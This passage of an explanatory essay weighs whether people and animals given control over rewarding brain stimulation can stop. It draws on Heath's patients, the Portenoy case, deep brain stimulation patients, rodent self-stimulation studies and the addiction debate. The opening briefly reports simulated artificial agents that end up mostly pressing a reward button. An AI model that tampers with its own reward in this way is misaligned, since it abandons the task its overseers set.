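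Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, and people learn very differently from these agents. But the result shows that an agent can end up doing little except pressing a button without choosing what brings the most reward, because easy relief may keep it from learning what the alternatives are worth. These agents had the button from the start, before they had learned to value anything else, whereas Paul got his after years of friendship and work. An artificial agent more like Paul would learn to value a task before it got a button, and would be free never to press it.

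## Whether people given control of their own electrodes could stop

A few hospital patients have been in roughly Paul's position. They had grown up and formed ordinary attachments before a surgeon implanted an electrode, and some controlled it with a button or dial that they could leave alone. But they were also ill, and their doctors were mostly not trying to find out whether they could stop.

### Heath's patients of 1963

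Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, and they kept the electrodes in for days at first and later for years. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate themselves.

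One of them had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, retold his case in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). By Delgado's account, the man had a small stimulator for several points in his brain, and a built-in counter recorded how often he chose each one over 17 weeks. He pressed most for a point in the septal region, near where Olds's stray electrode had ended up. He said this button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came, and he often felt impatient and anxious.

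In 17 weeks he must have had thousands of chances to leave the button alone, but we can't learn from the counter why he kept pressing it. Pressing it greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press even if he felt nothing. Someone who takes a tablet whenever they feel drowsy may take many without having trouble stopping. His failure to reach orgasm is harder to interpret. If he was pressing only to reach orgasm, he should have learned within a week or two that the button wouldn't produce one. Perhaps he valued the build-up for itself, or perhaps he wanted each press more than he enjoyed it.

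The other man had psychomotor epilepsy, in which seizures disturb awareness and behaviour, and accounts differ on which button he pressed most. Delgado writes that he too enjoyed the septal button and pressed it most, and that it often gave him sexual thoughts. In another version, which writers on brain stimulation often repeat, he most often pressed the button for a different site, which irritated him, because each press seemed to bring him close to a memory he could not quite recover.

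Heath's own summary fits the second version better, but it does not settle the matter. He concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". He may have been thinking of the narcoleptic man's wish to stay awake. But his conclusion would be odd if both men had pressed most at the site they liked best.

If the story about the memory is true, this man had a pleasant button available but mostly pressed an unpleasant one because he wanted to know what the memory was. A hedonist could say that he expected great relief when it came back. Either way, someone who saw only the press counts would have wrongly concluded that he most enjoyed the button that irritated him most.

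### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient is the man he called B-19, who was 24 and had epilepsy, chronic suicidal depression and a history of drug abuse. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. He was also gay, and Heath wanted to find out whether brain stimulation could make him heterosexual. For limited periods, Heath gave him a push-button device that let him stimulate several regions of his own brain, and he soon concentrated on the septal region.

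Accounts differ on how often he pressed. Gizmodo's *What's It Really Like To Have Your Pleasure Center Stimulated?* gives 850 times in three hours. Heath's own figures, as Scientific American quotes them, are 1,200 times in one three-hour period, 1,500 on another occasion and 900 on a third. The 1,200 presses average one every nine seconds, compared with about one every five seconds for Olds and Milner's first rat.

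Heath wrote that B-19 protested each time someone took the unit from him. The protests show that he wanted to continue at those moments, but they don't prove that he couldn't stop, as is sometimes implied. A child also protests when a parent switches off the television. Because other people ended the sessions, nobody found out whether B-19 would have put the unit down himself after five hours, or when he got hungry, or when a friend came to see him. Heath could have tested whether B-19 could refuse it simply by leaving him the unit and offering him something else he liked.

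B-19 also had poor alternatives. He was a depressed man on a hospital ward, without options such as an evening with friends. If lying on his bed gave him 1 unit of reward a minute, a button that gave a steady 2 would have kept him pressing all afternoon. We can therefore infer from his three hours of pressing that the button was better than the ward, but not by how much.

Berridge has questioned how much B-19 enjoyed the stimulation. According to Gizmodo's summary, he argues that a real pleasure button should not need pressing every twelve seconds or so, and that B-19 never said he felt great. The first point is weak, because if each press gave only a short burst of current, as it did for Olds's rats, B-19 would have had to press often however intense the pleasure was.

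The second point overstates the case. Heath recorded that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)", along with sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria, relaxation and confidence. Except for euphoria, these are fairly mild feelings for someone who pressed 1,200 times, and Heath had good reason to record any stronger ones he heard about. B-19 probably felt some pleasure, but the number of presses is a poor guide to how much.

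These reports also come from Heath, whose methods other scientists distrusted. Elliot Valenstein, who later worked with Berridge on rats, criticised Heath in a 1973 book for sloppy research and exaggerated results, and has since accused him of working without proper controls and "reading what he wanted into the data". These criticisms cast more doubt on what B-19 reportedly felt than on how often he pressed. Heath also paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19 while recording from wires in his head, and afterwards claimed that B-19 had become heterosexual. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this claim. A man in custody, dependent on a doctor who badly wanted a particular result, might well say what the doctor hoped to hear.

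But suggestion cannot explain everything patients feel. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the first patient whom the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano treated for severe depression, in 2003. They told her they had no particular expectations and asked her to mention anything she noticed. She noticed nothing at the electrode's lowest contact, even at 9 volts. When they tried the next contact, half a millimetre higher, she suddenly asked whether they were doing something to her, because she felt a great calm. The feeling vanished when they turned off the current. Another of Mayberg's patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited for her electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, but they never did. So the current can change how people feel when nobody has told them what to expect,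 and strongly expecting an effect is sometimes not enough to produce it, though neither case makes Heath's records more reliable.

### A woman who asked others to limit her access

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most informative case, a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain. The electrode was in a nucleus of her right thalamus that relays bodily sensation to the cortex. She could switch the current on when the pain was bad and adjust its strength with a dial.

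She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. It was most pleasurable when she ran the current continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, although the bursts did not bring her to orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints the doctors' description of what followed. At the worst times, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the tip of the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She kept using the stimulator even after several episodes in which her heart raced abnormally. In the two years before the report, her self-stimulation was also accompanied by frequent anxiety attacks, a feeling of being detached from herself, and periods of compulsive water drinking and almost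 complete inactivity.

She also tried to stop. At times she implored someone, presumably a family member, to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. Nautilus adds that her family finally pressed her to seek help, so she came to the doctors partly through other people's efforts.

B-19's case doesn't show whether he ever wanted to stop, but this woman evidently did, at least some of the time. She had a husband and children, so she was not pressing because her life was otherwise empty. Like Irene, she relapsed. Gizmodo reports that she felt good during stimulation but also guilty and anxious. Her guilt suggests that she cared about what she was neglecting, even if it didn't get her to put the dial down.

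Unlike Irene, this woman used the stimulator to treat pain, so whenever she gave it up, she also lost her pain relief. She may have demanded it back because she was hurting.

Suppose an hour with her family gives her 6 units of reward, minus whatever pain she is in, while an hour of stimulation removes the pain and gives her 3 units. On a day when pain reduces her reward by 1 unit an hour, she gets 5 from being with her family, so she does better without the stimulator. If the pain worsens and reduces her reward by 5, she gets only 1 from being with her family, and stimulation becomes the better option. A reward maximiser in her position would put the stimulator aside on good days and pick it up again on bad ones, which might look to an observer like a series of failed attempts to quit.

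But such a maximiser would have no reason to involve anyone else, since she could keep the stimulator in a drawer and take it out when the pain got worse. Asking another person to keep it makes sense only if she expected to reach for it at times when she thought beforehand that she shouldn't. The pain can't have surprised her every time, because she went through the same sequence more than once. Pain may well explain some of her demands to have the stimulator back, but not why she wanted it out of her reach.

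Hyperbolic discounting explains this more easily, since her preference could have reversed whenever the stimulator was nearby. She would then have been pursuing reward both when she gave the stimulator up and when she demanded it back. It is equally possible that she wanted to look after her children for their own sake and that a strong trained pull towards the dial kept defeating that desire, which would have produced the same behaviour.

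She could evidently do without the stimulator for a while when somebody else had it, but she found it much harder to leave alone when it was within reach. She kept using it after several episodes of a racing heart, which most people would consider a good enough reason to stop. That is stronger evidence of an impaired ability to stop than anything in Heath's records, though someone who found the stimulator rewarding enough might knowingly have accepted the danger.

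The current may have affected her judgement. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, and her levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. Her verbal abilities got worse, while her spatial abilities improved. A person who decides to use the stimulator for half an hour may not be thinking as clearly when the time is up. If so, she might have found it easier not to start than to stop, apart from how much she enjoyed it.

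Portenoy and colleagues concluded that her case establishes "the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation", the general name for treatment with implanted electrodes. A single case can't show how often this happens. Doctors have seen other patients stimulate themselves for whole days, at maximum strength and sometimes into convulsions, but nobody would have had a reason to write a case report about patients who used their stimulators sensibly.

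### When more current is too much

Patients do not always want the strongest available current. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. He had no button for stimulating himself. When he went to a hospital in Tübingen to have his battery changed, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety at each one from 1 to 10.

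| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | about normal | about normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy felt almost out of control. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also make the expensive battery last longer. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be "a little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, telling him that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that he should leave room for natural changes of mood. The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts.

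His dislike of 5 volts is consistent with maximising reward, because a reward maximiser who controlled the dial would turn it to 4 and leave it there. If we subtract his anxiety from his happiness, which is a crude measure, he scores −6 at 1 volt, −3 at 2 and 10 at 4. At 5 volts he can score no more than 3, because the happiness scale ends at 10.

His agreement to 3 volts is more interesting, because he had just felt the effect of 4. He may have wanted a normal life more than a blissful one, been concerned about the battery, or deferred to the doctor. The next day he asked to be a little happier, which suggests that the compromise did not satisfy him for long. He still did not ask to be as happy as possible, but he may have kept his request small to persuade a cautious doctor.

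We can't learn much from his case about whether people can stop, because he didn't choose to; he accepted his doctor's refusal to raise the setting. In a 2012 article called *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond a therapeutic setting just because a patient asks, just as patients don't decide how a heart pacemaker is set. After a short time the man stopped coming to his check-ups. Frank wonders whether he found another doctor willing to make him happy, but he may equally have been doing well enough at 3 volts that he saw no need to come.

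Other patients have reacted in a similar way to an unexpected high. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience*, an interview study with 18 obsessive-compulsive patients, found that seven had experienced about two days of unusually high spirits after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed it and wished it would last longer, but two also found their energy and high spirits a bit too much.

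Early brain mapping suggests that few sites make people strongly want more stimulation. Delgado describes tests of 643 electrode contacts in 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. At 360 contacts, stimulation made the patients relaxed, comfortable or slightly sleepy. At 31, it put them in a distinctly good mood, and they sometimes wanted more. At only eight, they became euphoric beyond normal limits, laughed out loud and asked for more. About 200 contacts produced anxiety, sadness or other unpleasant reactions.

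At three further contacts, the patients enjoyed the stimulation at first, then felt completely satisfied and wanted no more for some time. Stopping took no resolve, because the current had met a need or felt as if it had. Water works the same way in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Heath's narcoleptic patient and Portenoy's patient never got this satisfaction from their buttons. If most rewarding sites worked like these three, Nora would put her button down every evening without thinking about it, and we would learn no more about her motives from that than from the fact that she stops eating when she is full.

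### Patients who turn the current up and down

Today many people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes that reduce their tremor and stiffness, and some can adjust the current at home. Their behaviour is better evidence than B-19's of what people do with a control that nobody takes away, although most feel nothing like euphoria.

One man with an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus, a common target for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, found that he could produce a "morphine like" sensation by switching the device on and off. According to Mind Hacks, he became quite fond of it. *Self‐stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, diDonato and colleagues, 2006) apparently describes the same patient. He had to turn the current off repeatedly to get the feeling, so he stopped each time in order to get the next burst. Someone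 who saw him switch it off once could easily have mistaken this for restraint.

In a more recent group of 82 Parkinson's patients, nine developed an elevated or irritable mood when the current changed. One of them, a 47-year-old man, would temporarily turn up the current himself, usually before exercise. For ten or fifteen minutes afterward he was impulsive and irritable, talked fast and had trouble concentrating, and twice he had a panic attack. These episodes ended when he turned the current down again.

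With a working control within reach, he repeatedly increased the stimulation of his own brain and then chose to reduce it, which people doubt B-19 could have done. But it isn't clear that he was giving up anything he enjoyed. He seems to have wanted the extra current for moving about, and once the exercise was over he had little reason to put up with feeling agitated.

During the same period he was secretly taking much more of his Parkinson's medication than his doctors had prescribed. He had a history of compulsively using these drugs, which act on the dopamine system. His doctors reduced the drugs, had him log his doses daily and use a pill box, and asked his wife to help hold him to the plan. Five years after surgery his mood was stable. He could turn down the current without help but needed a good deal of help to cut down on his tablets, so his ability to stop depended on what he was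 trying to stop.

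## What distinguishes animals that stop from animals that go on

No doctor could ethically have tested what it would take to make B-19 stop. Experimenters can get closer to an answer with rats and mice, because they can leave a lever in place for weeks, require more presses for each stimulation, or make pressing it painful. Their best-known result is that rats will press for stimulation until they starve, which suggests that an animal with such a lever can't stop.

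### The rats that starved

The example of the starving rats comes mainly from *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). In the usual account, the rats could press a lever for food during only one hour a day, and a second lever delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the second lever that they starved.

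The schedule made this choice unusually harsh because a rat had to eat a whole day's food in the only hour when it could stimulate itself, so pressing left it less time to eat. It also had no way of knowing that it would starve if it kept pressing. A rat that compared only the next press with the next bite could starve without ever preferring stimulation to staying alive.

These rats get much less reward by starving than they would by stopping to eat, though people sometimes cite them as perfect pleasure-seekers. A rat that spends its whole daily hour on stimulation and dies after ten days gets ten hours of it. If it spent half of each hour eating and lived for two more years, it would get 365 hours. Only a rat that discounted the future very steeply would maximise reward by starving.

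The outcome is different when the lever is always available. The rat that reportedly pressed about 850,000 times in 20 days is probably the one that Valenstein and Beer (1964) describe in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*. The experimenters ended the session, and they saw no sign in the rat's daily record that it would have stopped by itself. But a rat can't live for 20 days without water, so this one must have left the lever many times to drink and come back each time.

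### Switching off what they had switched on

Animals also turn off stimulation that they have worked to turn on. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Septal Stimulation on Escape Behaviour* (Gardner, 1966) reviews the early studies. In 1958 W. W. Roberts tested 14 cats with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Nine pressed a bar more than usual when each press brought half a second of current. When he left the current on, all 14 learned to go to a place where it stopped, but none learned to go there before it started. Roberts suggested that the current was rewarding at first and became unpleasant if it continued.

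Bower and Miller found the same pattern in rats and proposed that the unpleasant phase came too late for the animals to connect it with the start of the current. They tested this by following brief stimulation with a foot shock. Rats learned to avoid the stimulation if the shock reached full strength within one second, but not if it took three. An animal may therefore keep starting something it will soon want to end, because it has learned only what the first moments are like.

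An animal can release a lever without deciding to stop, however. Valenstein and Valenstein found that rats let go of a bar after about a second when they had to hold it down to keep the current on. When the rats could press one bar to start the current and another to end it, they left it on for ten seconds or more. Valenstein thought the current had made their muscles move and forced them off the single bar.

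*Dissociating the determinants of self-stimulation* (Atrens, Sinden and Hunt) distinguishes several reasons why rats end stimulation. The reward may fade, the current may become unpleasant, or switching it off may itself be rewarding. In the experiments, stimulation at the front of the hypothalamus became unpleasant after five seconds. Rats also switched off stimulation further back, where the same test showed no such change, and Atrens and colleagues suggest that they did so because switching it off was rewarding. The Parkinson's patient who turned his device off and on for a "morphine like" feeling may have been doing something similar.

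When the reward from a current fades, it can be worth switching the current off while it is still pleasant. Suppose the current gives 6 units of reward a second at first, this rate falls by 2 units every second, and a one-second pause restores it completely. The current becomes unpleasant after three seconds, but by Charnov's rule a maximiser should switch it off after about 1.6 seconds. The current is then still giving 2.7 units a second, but that is also the average the maximiser can get, including the pauses, by repeating the cycle.

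Rats can also keep a current below its maximum strength. Stein and Ray (1959) gave them two levers that delivered the same brief stimulation, but one raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a narrow range. The German patient similarly preferred less than the maximum, finding 5 volts too much.

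Some animals leave the lever alone because they get nothing from it. In one study that Gardner describes, nine rats had electrodes at almost the same spot in the septal area, and the current was rewarding for only four of them. So an experimenter has to check that the stimulation is worth about as much to both animals before concluding that one has more self-restraint than the other.

### Sugar, prices and rewards for waiting

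If rats always preferred stimulation to food, they would choose it over sugar even when hungry. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, offered five rats this choice after reducing them to about 90 per cent of their normal weight. On each of 100 trials, a rat could take either half a second of stimulation or sugar pellets, one in some sessions and two in others. The stimulation ranged from barely rewarding to strong enough to keep the rat pressing at nearly its top speed.

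The rats preferred sugar at some stimulation strengths, had no clear preference at others, and never reliably preferred stimulation. They took sugar somewhat more often as a session went on, so they were not just eating until they were full and then turning to the other lever. Unlike the rats in Arvanitogiannis's review, they did not switch to stimulation as it got stronger, but a study of only five animals could easily have missed a moderate shift.

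These rats may have valued stimulation just as the starving ones did, and chosen food because the experiment was timed differently. McMurray and colleagues imposed a five-second pause after each choice, so a rat that took a sugar pellet missed only one burst of stimulation. Suppose a burst is worth 1 unit, a pellet is worth 3, and a pellet takes five seconds to eat. With a pause after every choice, the pellet is the better option. If the rat can instead press a lever once a second, eating the pellet means missing five bursts, so stimulation is better.

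Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, instead changed how much work mice had to do for each stimulation. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen brain cells respond to light, so that a mouse could press a lever to stimulate its own dopamine neurons for five seconds through an optical fibre. The mice pressed as much in the second hour as in the first, so they did not seem to become sated as they would with food.

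When the number of presses required for each stimulation rose from one to three and then to five, the mice pressed more and received about as many stimulations as before. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they wanted as much stimulation as they could get. Unless the five-second pauses had already limited them, they could have got more by pressing more when fewer presses were required, and a mouse that valued every extra stimulation equally would have done so. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the mice were maintaining a preferred rate. Their pressing soon declined when the requirement rose by five presses after every stimulation, so there was a limit to how many presses they would make for a single stimulation.

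In another test, the mice received stimulation every ten seconds as long as they left the lever alone, and a press delayed the next stimulation by 15 seconds. All four mice soon pressed less, since they now got stimulation by not pressing.

The mice cut their pressing even faster when the laser stopped working altogether. Animals usually take longer to stop pressing when a lever no longer delivers food. The mice may have been sensitive to what a press would bring, or each stimulation may excite an animal into pressing again, so that pressing falls off quickly without it. Olds's first rat, which needed one free shock to start again, also fits the second explanation.

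Rossi and colleagues also let mice keep the laser on for as long as they held the lever down. The mice held it for less and less time, though a mouse that enjoyed the stimulation from the first moment should have learned to hold on. The mice may have enjoyed something that came later, or the moment when the laser turned off.

### Mice that accept electric shocks

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, made it painful for mice to keep stimulating their own dopamine neurons. These neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to much of the reward system. Five seconds after the last required lever press, a laser delivered 30 short bursts of light. Over 12 days, the number of presses required rose from one to three, and the mice learned to take the permitted maximum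 of 80 stimulations within the first hour of a session.

Pascoli and colleagues then limited sessions to 40 stimulations or one hour. After three such sessions, they added a half-second foot shock to every third stimulation, and a new signal warned the mouse of each shock. They chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar water. A mouse that took all 40 stimulations would receive 13 shocks.

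By the last of four sessions with shocks, 10 of the 34 mice had cut their self-stimulation by more than 80 per cent, and 23 had cut it by less than 20 per cent. Only one fell in between. Other mice went through the same procedure with cocaine or sugar water.

| Reward | Mice | Went on | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
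| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The mice that went on did not seem to value the stimulation more than those that stopped. Before the shocks began, Pascoli and colleagues raised the number of presses required for each stimulation within a session until each mouse gave up. The number at which it gave up, called the breakpoint, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The groups had also pressed equally often and reached the limit of 80 equally fast. The mice that went on did not seem to be less sensitive to pain either, since both groups pulled their tails out of hot water equally quickly in a separate test.

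One difference had appeared during training. All the mice made some presses that had no effect because a stimulation was already on its way. By the last training sessions, the mice that would later accept the shocks made more of these presses than the others in the five seconds before the laser came on. Pascoli and colleagues interpret this as impulsiveness, an inability to wait. The difference was absent in the first sessions, so the mice may have become impulsive while stimulating themselves.

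The groups also differed in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Its neurons fired more readily in the mice that went on. Mice that received the same shocks without controlling them did not show this change, so the shocks alone did not cause it. When Pascoli and colleagues used a drug to quieten these neurons in another 16 mice, only five went on despite the shocks. Later, without the drug, 14 of the same mice went on. They may have got used to the shocks by then, but five out of 16 is also well below the 23 out of 34 that went on in the first group.

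In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, Pascoli et al. (2018) traced the difference to the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. These connections were stronger in the mice that went on. When the researchers strengthened them in mice that had stopped, those mice began pressing despite the shocks. Weakening them in mice that had gone on had the opposite effect. Changing an animal's connections and seeing its behaviour change is much better evidence of a cause than a difference between two groups.

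It is not known why the connections differed. According to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), the mice were genetically identical, and the researchers suggested that individual experience might have altered how their genes worked. In a later study with cocaine, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli et al. (2022) found that connections to one type of striatal cell grew stronger in every animal that learned to take the drug. Connections to another type grew stronger during the sessions with shocks, and only in the animals that went on. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore develop only when the animals face punishment.

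*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps to produce rapid defensive reactions such as freezing and fleeing. Neurons in this region responded less to the shocks in the mice that went on. At first, six of 20 mice went on. After Yang and colleagues quietened the region with a drug, 16 of the 20 did. Activating it in another group reduced the number only slightly, from 12 of 24 to seven, but the mice that had gone on took significantly less stimulation. Neither treatment changed how much the mice pressed when there were no shocks.

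Breakpoints and sensitivity to heat were again similar in the two groups. But the mice that went on had taken more stimulation before the shocks began. Yang and colleagues think these mice may have been pressing more out of habit.

### Do the mice that go on still weigh the shock?

These mice may weigh the stimulation against the shock, as the others do, but mind the shock less. Or they may have stopped weighing the two at all, in which case they would go on however much the shock hurt.

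On the first reading, a modest difference in how much the mice mind the shock is enough to divide them sharply into those that stop and those that go on. Suppose a stimulation is worth 10 units to every mouse, and doing something else in the same time is worth 4. One stimulation in three comes with a shock, which subtracts C units, so a stimulation is worth 10 − C/3 on average. This is more than 4 as long as C is below 18. A mouse for which C is 15 gets an average of 5 units per stimulation and goes on, while one for which C is 21 gets 3 and stops.

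The same calculation can account for the other rewards. If a dose of cocaine is worth 8, only mice for which the penalty of a shock is below 12 will go on. If sugar water is worth 6, the penalty has to be below 6. If the penalty is below 12 for few mice and below 6 for none, most would go on for stimulation, a few for cocaine and none for sugar water. These values are invented to fit the pattern, so they show only that the pattern doesn't require two kinds of mouse.

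The two groups had similar breakpoints, which supports this reading because it suggests that the stimulation was worth about the same to both. This evidence is not conclusive, because when C is close to 18 for a mouse, a difference in value too small to detect in 34 animals could determine whether it stops or goes on. The superior colliculus results also fit this reading. Quietening that region changed how mice responded to the shocks but did not change their ordinary pressing, as one would expect if it made them give less weight to a shock.

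The futile presses, and the heavier pressing that Yang and colleagues saw before any shocks, favour the second reading. An animal that presses out of habit may go on because the shock does not interrupt the habit. *The transition to compulsion in addiction* (Lüscher et al.) describes a conflict in the evidence. Experiments with dopamine stimulation suggest that control from the cortex gets stronger in animals that go on, while much of the research on addictive drugs suggests that habit takes over as the prefrontal cortex loses control. Quietening part of the cortex made more of the mice stop, which would be odd if they had simply lost control by the cortex. But stronger connections from the cortex could make a press seem more valuable, make the shock count for less, or make pressing more automatic, and we can't tell which from the connections alone.

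Changing the terms of the choice would help to show whether a mouse that goes on is still weighing the shock against the reward. If the mouse for which a shock is worth −15 is weighing them, it should stop when every stimulation brings a shock, since each would then be worth −5. It should also stop if the experimenter halves the value of the stimulation, or adds a second lever that gives 6 units without a shock. A mouse that had stopped weighing would go on in all three cases. The shock experiments so far have mostly used one strength of shock, with every third reward, and have offered the mice nothing else worth working for, much as B-19 had little to stop for on his ward.

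Before introducing shocks, Pascoli and colleagues injected trained mice with cocaine just before they could stimulate themselves. At the highest dose, the mice took about 30 stimulations in 45 minutes instead of about 85. They evidently pressed less when they already had a similar reward from another source. If mice that accept shocks also pressed less after cocaine, their pressing would still depend on how much the stimulation was worth to them.

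Some of the mice that stopped may not have been weighing costs against rewards either. A mouse that freezes when the warning signal comes on will stop pressing, however much it values the stimulation. Since the superior colliculus helps to produce freezing, quietening it may have made mice less likely to freeze without changing any comparison of costs and rewards. A second lever that delivered the same stimulation without shocks would help to test this too. A mouse that was weighing costs and rewards should move to that lever, whereas a frightened mouse might press neither.

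Even a mouse that stops after careful weighing may be a reward maximiser, like Olds's rats, which stopped crossing the electrified grid once the shock was strong enough. The other animals that stopped or cut back did so when the reward became harder to get, when the laser no longer worked, or when waiting brought more reward. None of them had the chance to accept less reward for the sake of something else, such as a cage-mate's comfort.

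Going on is no better than stopping as a sign that an animal maximises reward. The mouse for which a shock reduces reward by 15 maximises its reward by going on, but one that presses from habit may be losing reward with every shock. A purely reward-seeking mouse could stop or go on, depending on how much the shocks hurt it.

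## When going on is compelled and when it is chosen

A mouse that keeps stimulating itself despite foot shocks can't tell us whether it wanted to stop, but many people who keep taking a drug say they have tried to quit and failed. Philosophers and scientists have therefore argued hardest about what "could stop" means in the case of addiction. Drugs differ from a button in that many cause withdrawal, but they raise the same question of whether the person is able to stop.

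### Three standards of ability

One standard of control is whether a person would stop if they decided to. *NIDA and Naturalism* uses a similar one, on which a behaviour is within a person's control if they could refrain from it if they wanted to. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder don't control their hand-washing, because they are practically unable to stop however much they would like to. Nora meets the standard if deciding to stop would be enough to make her put the button down.

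But someone so absorbed in the button that she never thought of stopping could meet this standard and still press all day. So we can also ask whether a person would stop if they had a strong enough reason. William James quoted a drinker who said he would cross the path of a firing cannon to get to a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, doubt that addicts behave like this. They think an addict would go round the cannon or wait for a lull, just as smokers on a plane wait until it lands.

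People differ in how strong a reason they need to stop. Nora might stop for a phone call, and Irene only for a fire. Holton and Berridge are also unsure whether calling a desire irresistible would mean that no incentive would overcome it or that no incentive could. A craving might persist despite every incentive a person ever meets, yet be overcome by one that nobody has thought of offering.

The third standard is whether a person can keep to the decision over time. Suppose Irene has a 98 per cent chance of keeping her resolution on any given day, and each day is independent of the others. Her chance of lasting a month is then 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, falling to 16 per cent for three months and less than one in a thousand for a year. Someone who followed her for a year would probably conclude that she couldn't stop, even though someone who watched her on a typical day would conclude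 that she could. If her daily chance were 99.9 per cent, she would have a 69 per cent chance of lasting the year.

Irene meets the first two standards, since she puts the button down when she decides to and would drop it in a fire. She fails the third because she soon picks it up again.

A person can also fail the first standard without being tempted by anything. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, argue that most people with severe depression can weigh up a treatment and consent to it, but may be unable to carry out decisions that take a lot of effort. Beeker and colleagues expect deep brain stimulation to increase these patients' autonomy by relieving the depression. If they are right, brain stimulation can sometimes help people act on their decisions.

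### Frankfurt's addicts

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined three people addicted to a drug, none of whom could resist it. They differ in how they regard their own craving.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as press a button. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand theirs, but doesn't want to take it. Usually, though, someone who wants to have a desire also wants it to move him to act, and Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. For example, a man may want his desire to work to be stronger than his other desires, so that he sits down at his desk.

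The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He struggles every time and always loses. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt classes all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, so he would class Olds's rats as wantons too. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

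The willing addict cannot stop taking the drug, but he wants to take it and wants to have that desire. Frankfurt concludes that his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether he liked it or not, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will. According to Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, the unwilling and willing addicts both lack control over their actions but differ in how far those actions express who they are.

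The unwilling addict may want only reward even though he fights his craving, since, like Irene, he may be trying to protect a larger reward later. The willing addict's attitude is just as ambiguous, because he may treasure his craving for the pleasure it leads to or because he believes that a serious poet ought to drink. To know whether a person wants only reward, we would have to know why they want to keep or lose their desires.

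### Disease, choice and craving

Frankfurt could simply stipulate that the craving always wins. Whether it does in real addicts is disputed.

The psychiatrist Nora Volkow, who long directed the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, is the best-known defender of the view that addiction is a brain disease. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes this school's definition of addiction as a severe, chronic condition with "a substantial loss of self-control", in which people take drugs compulsively although they want to stop. Compulsion would explain why people keep taking a drug that is ruining their lives. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* summarises the orthodox view as the claim that addicts are unable to avoid drugs and would do so if they could.

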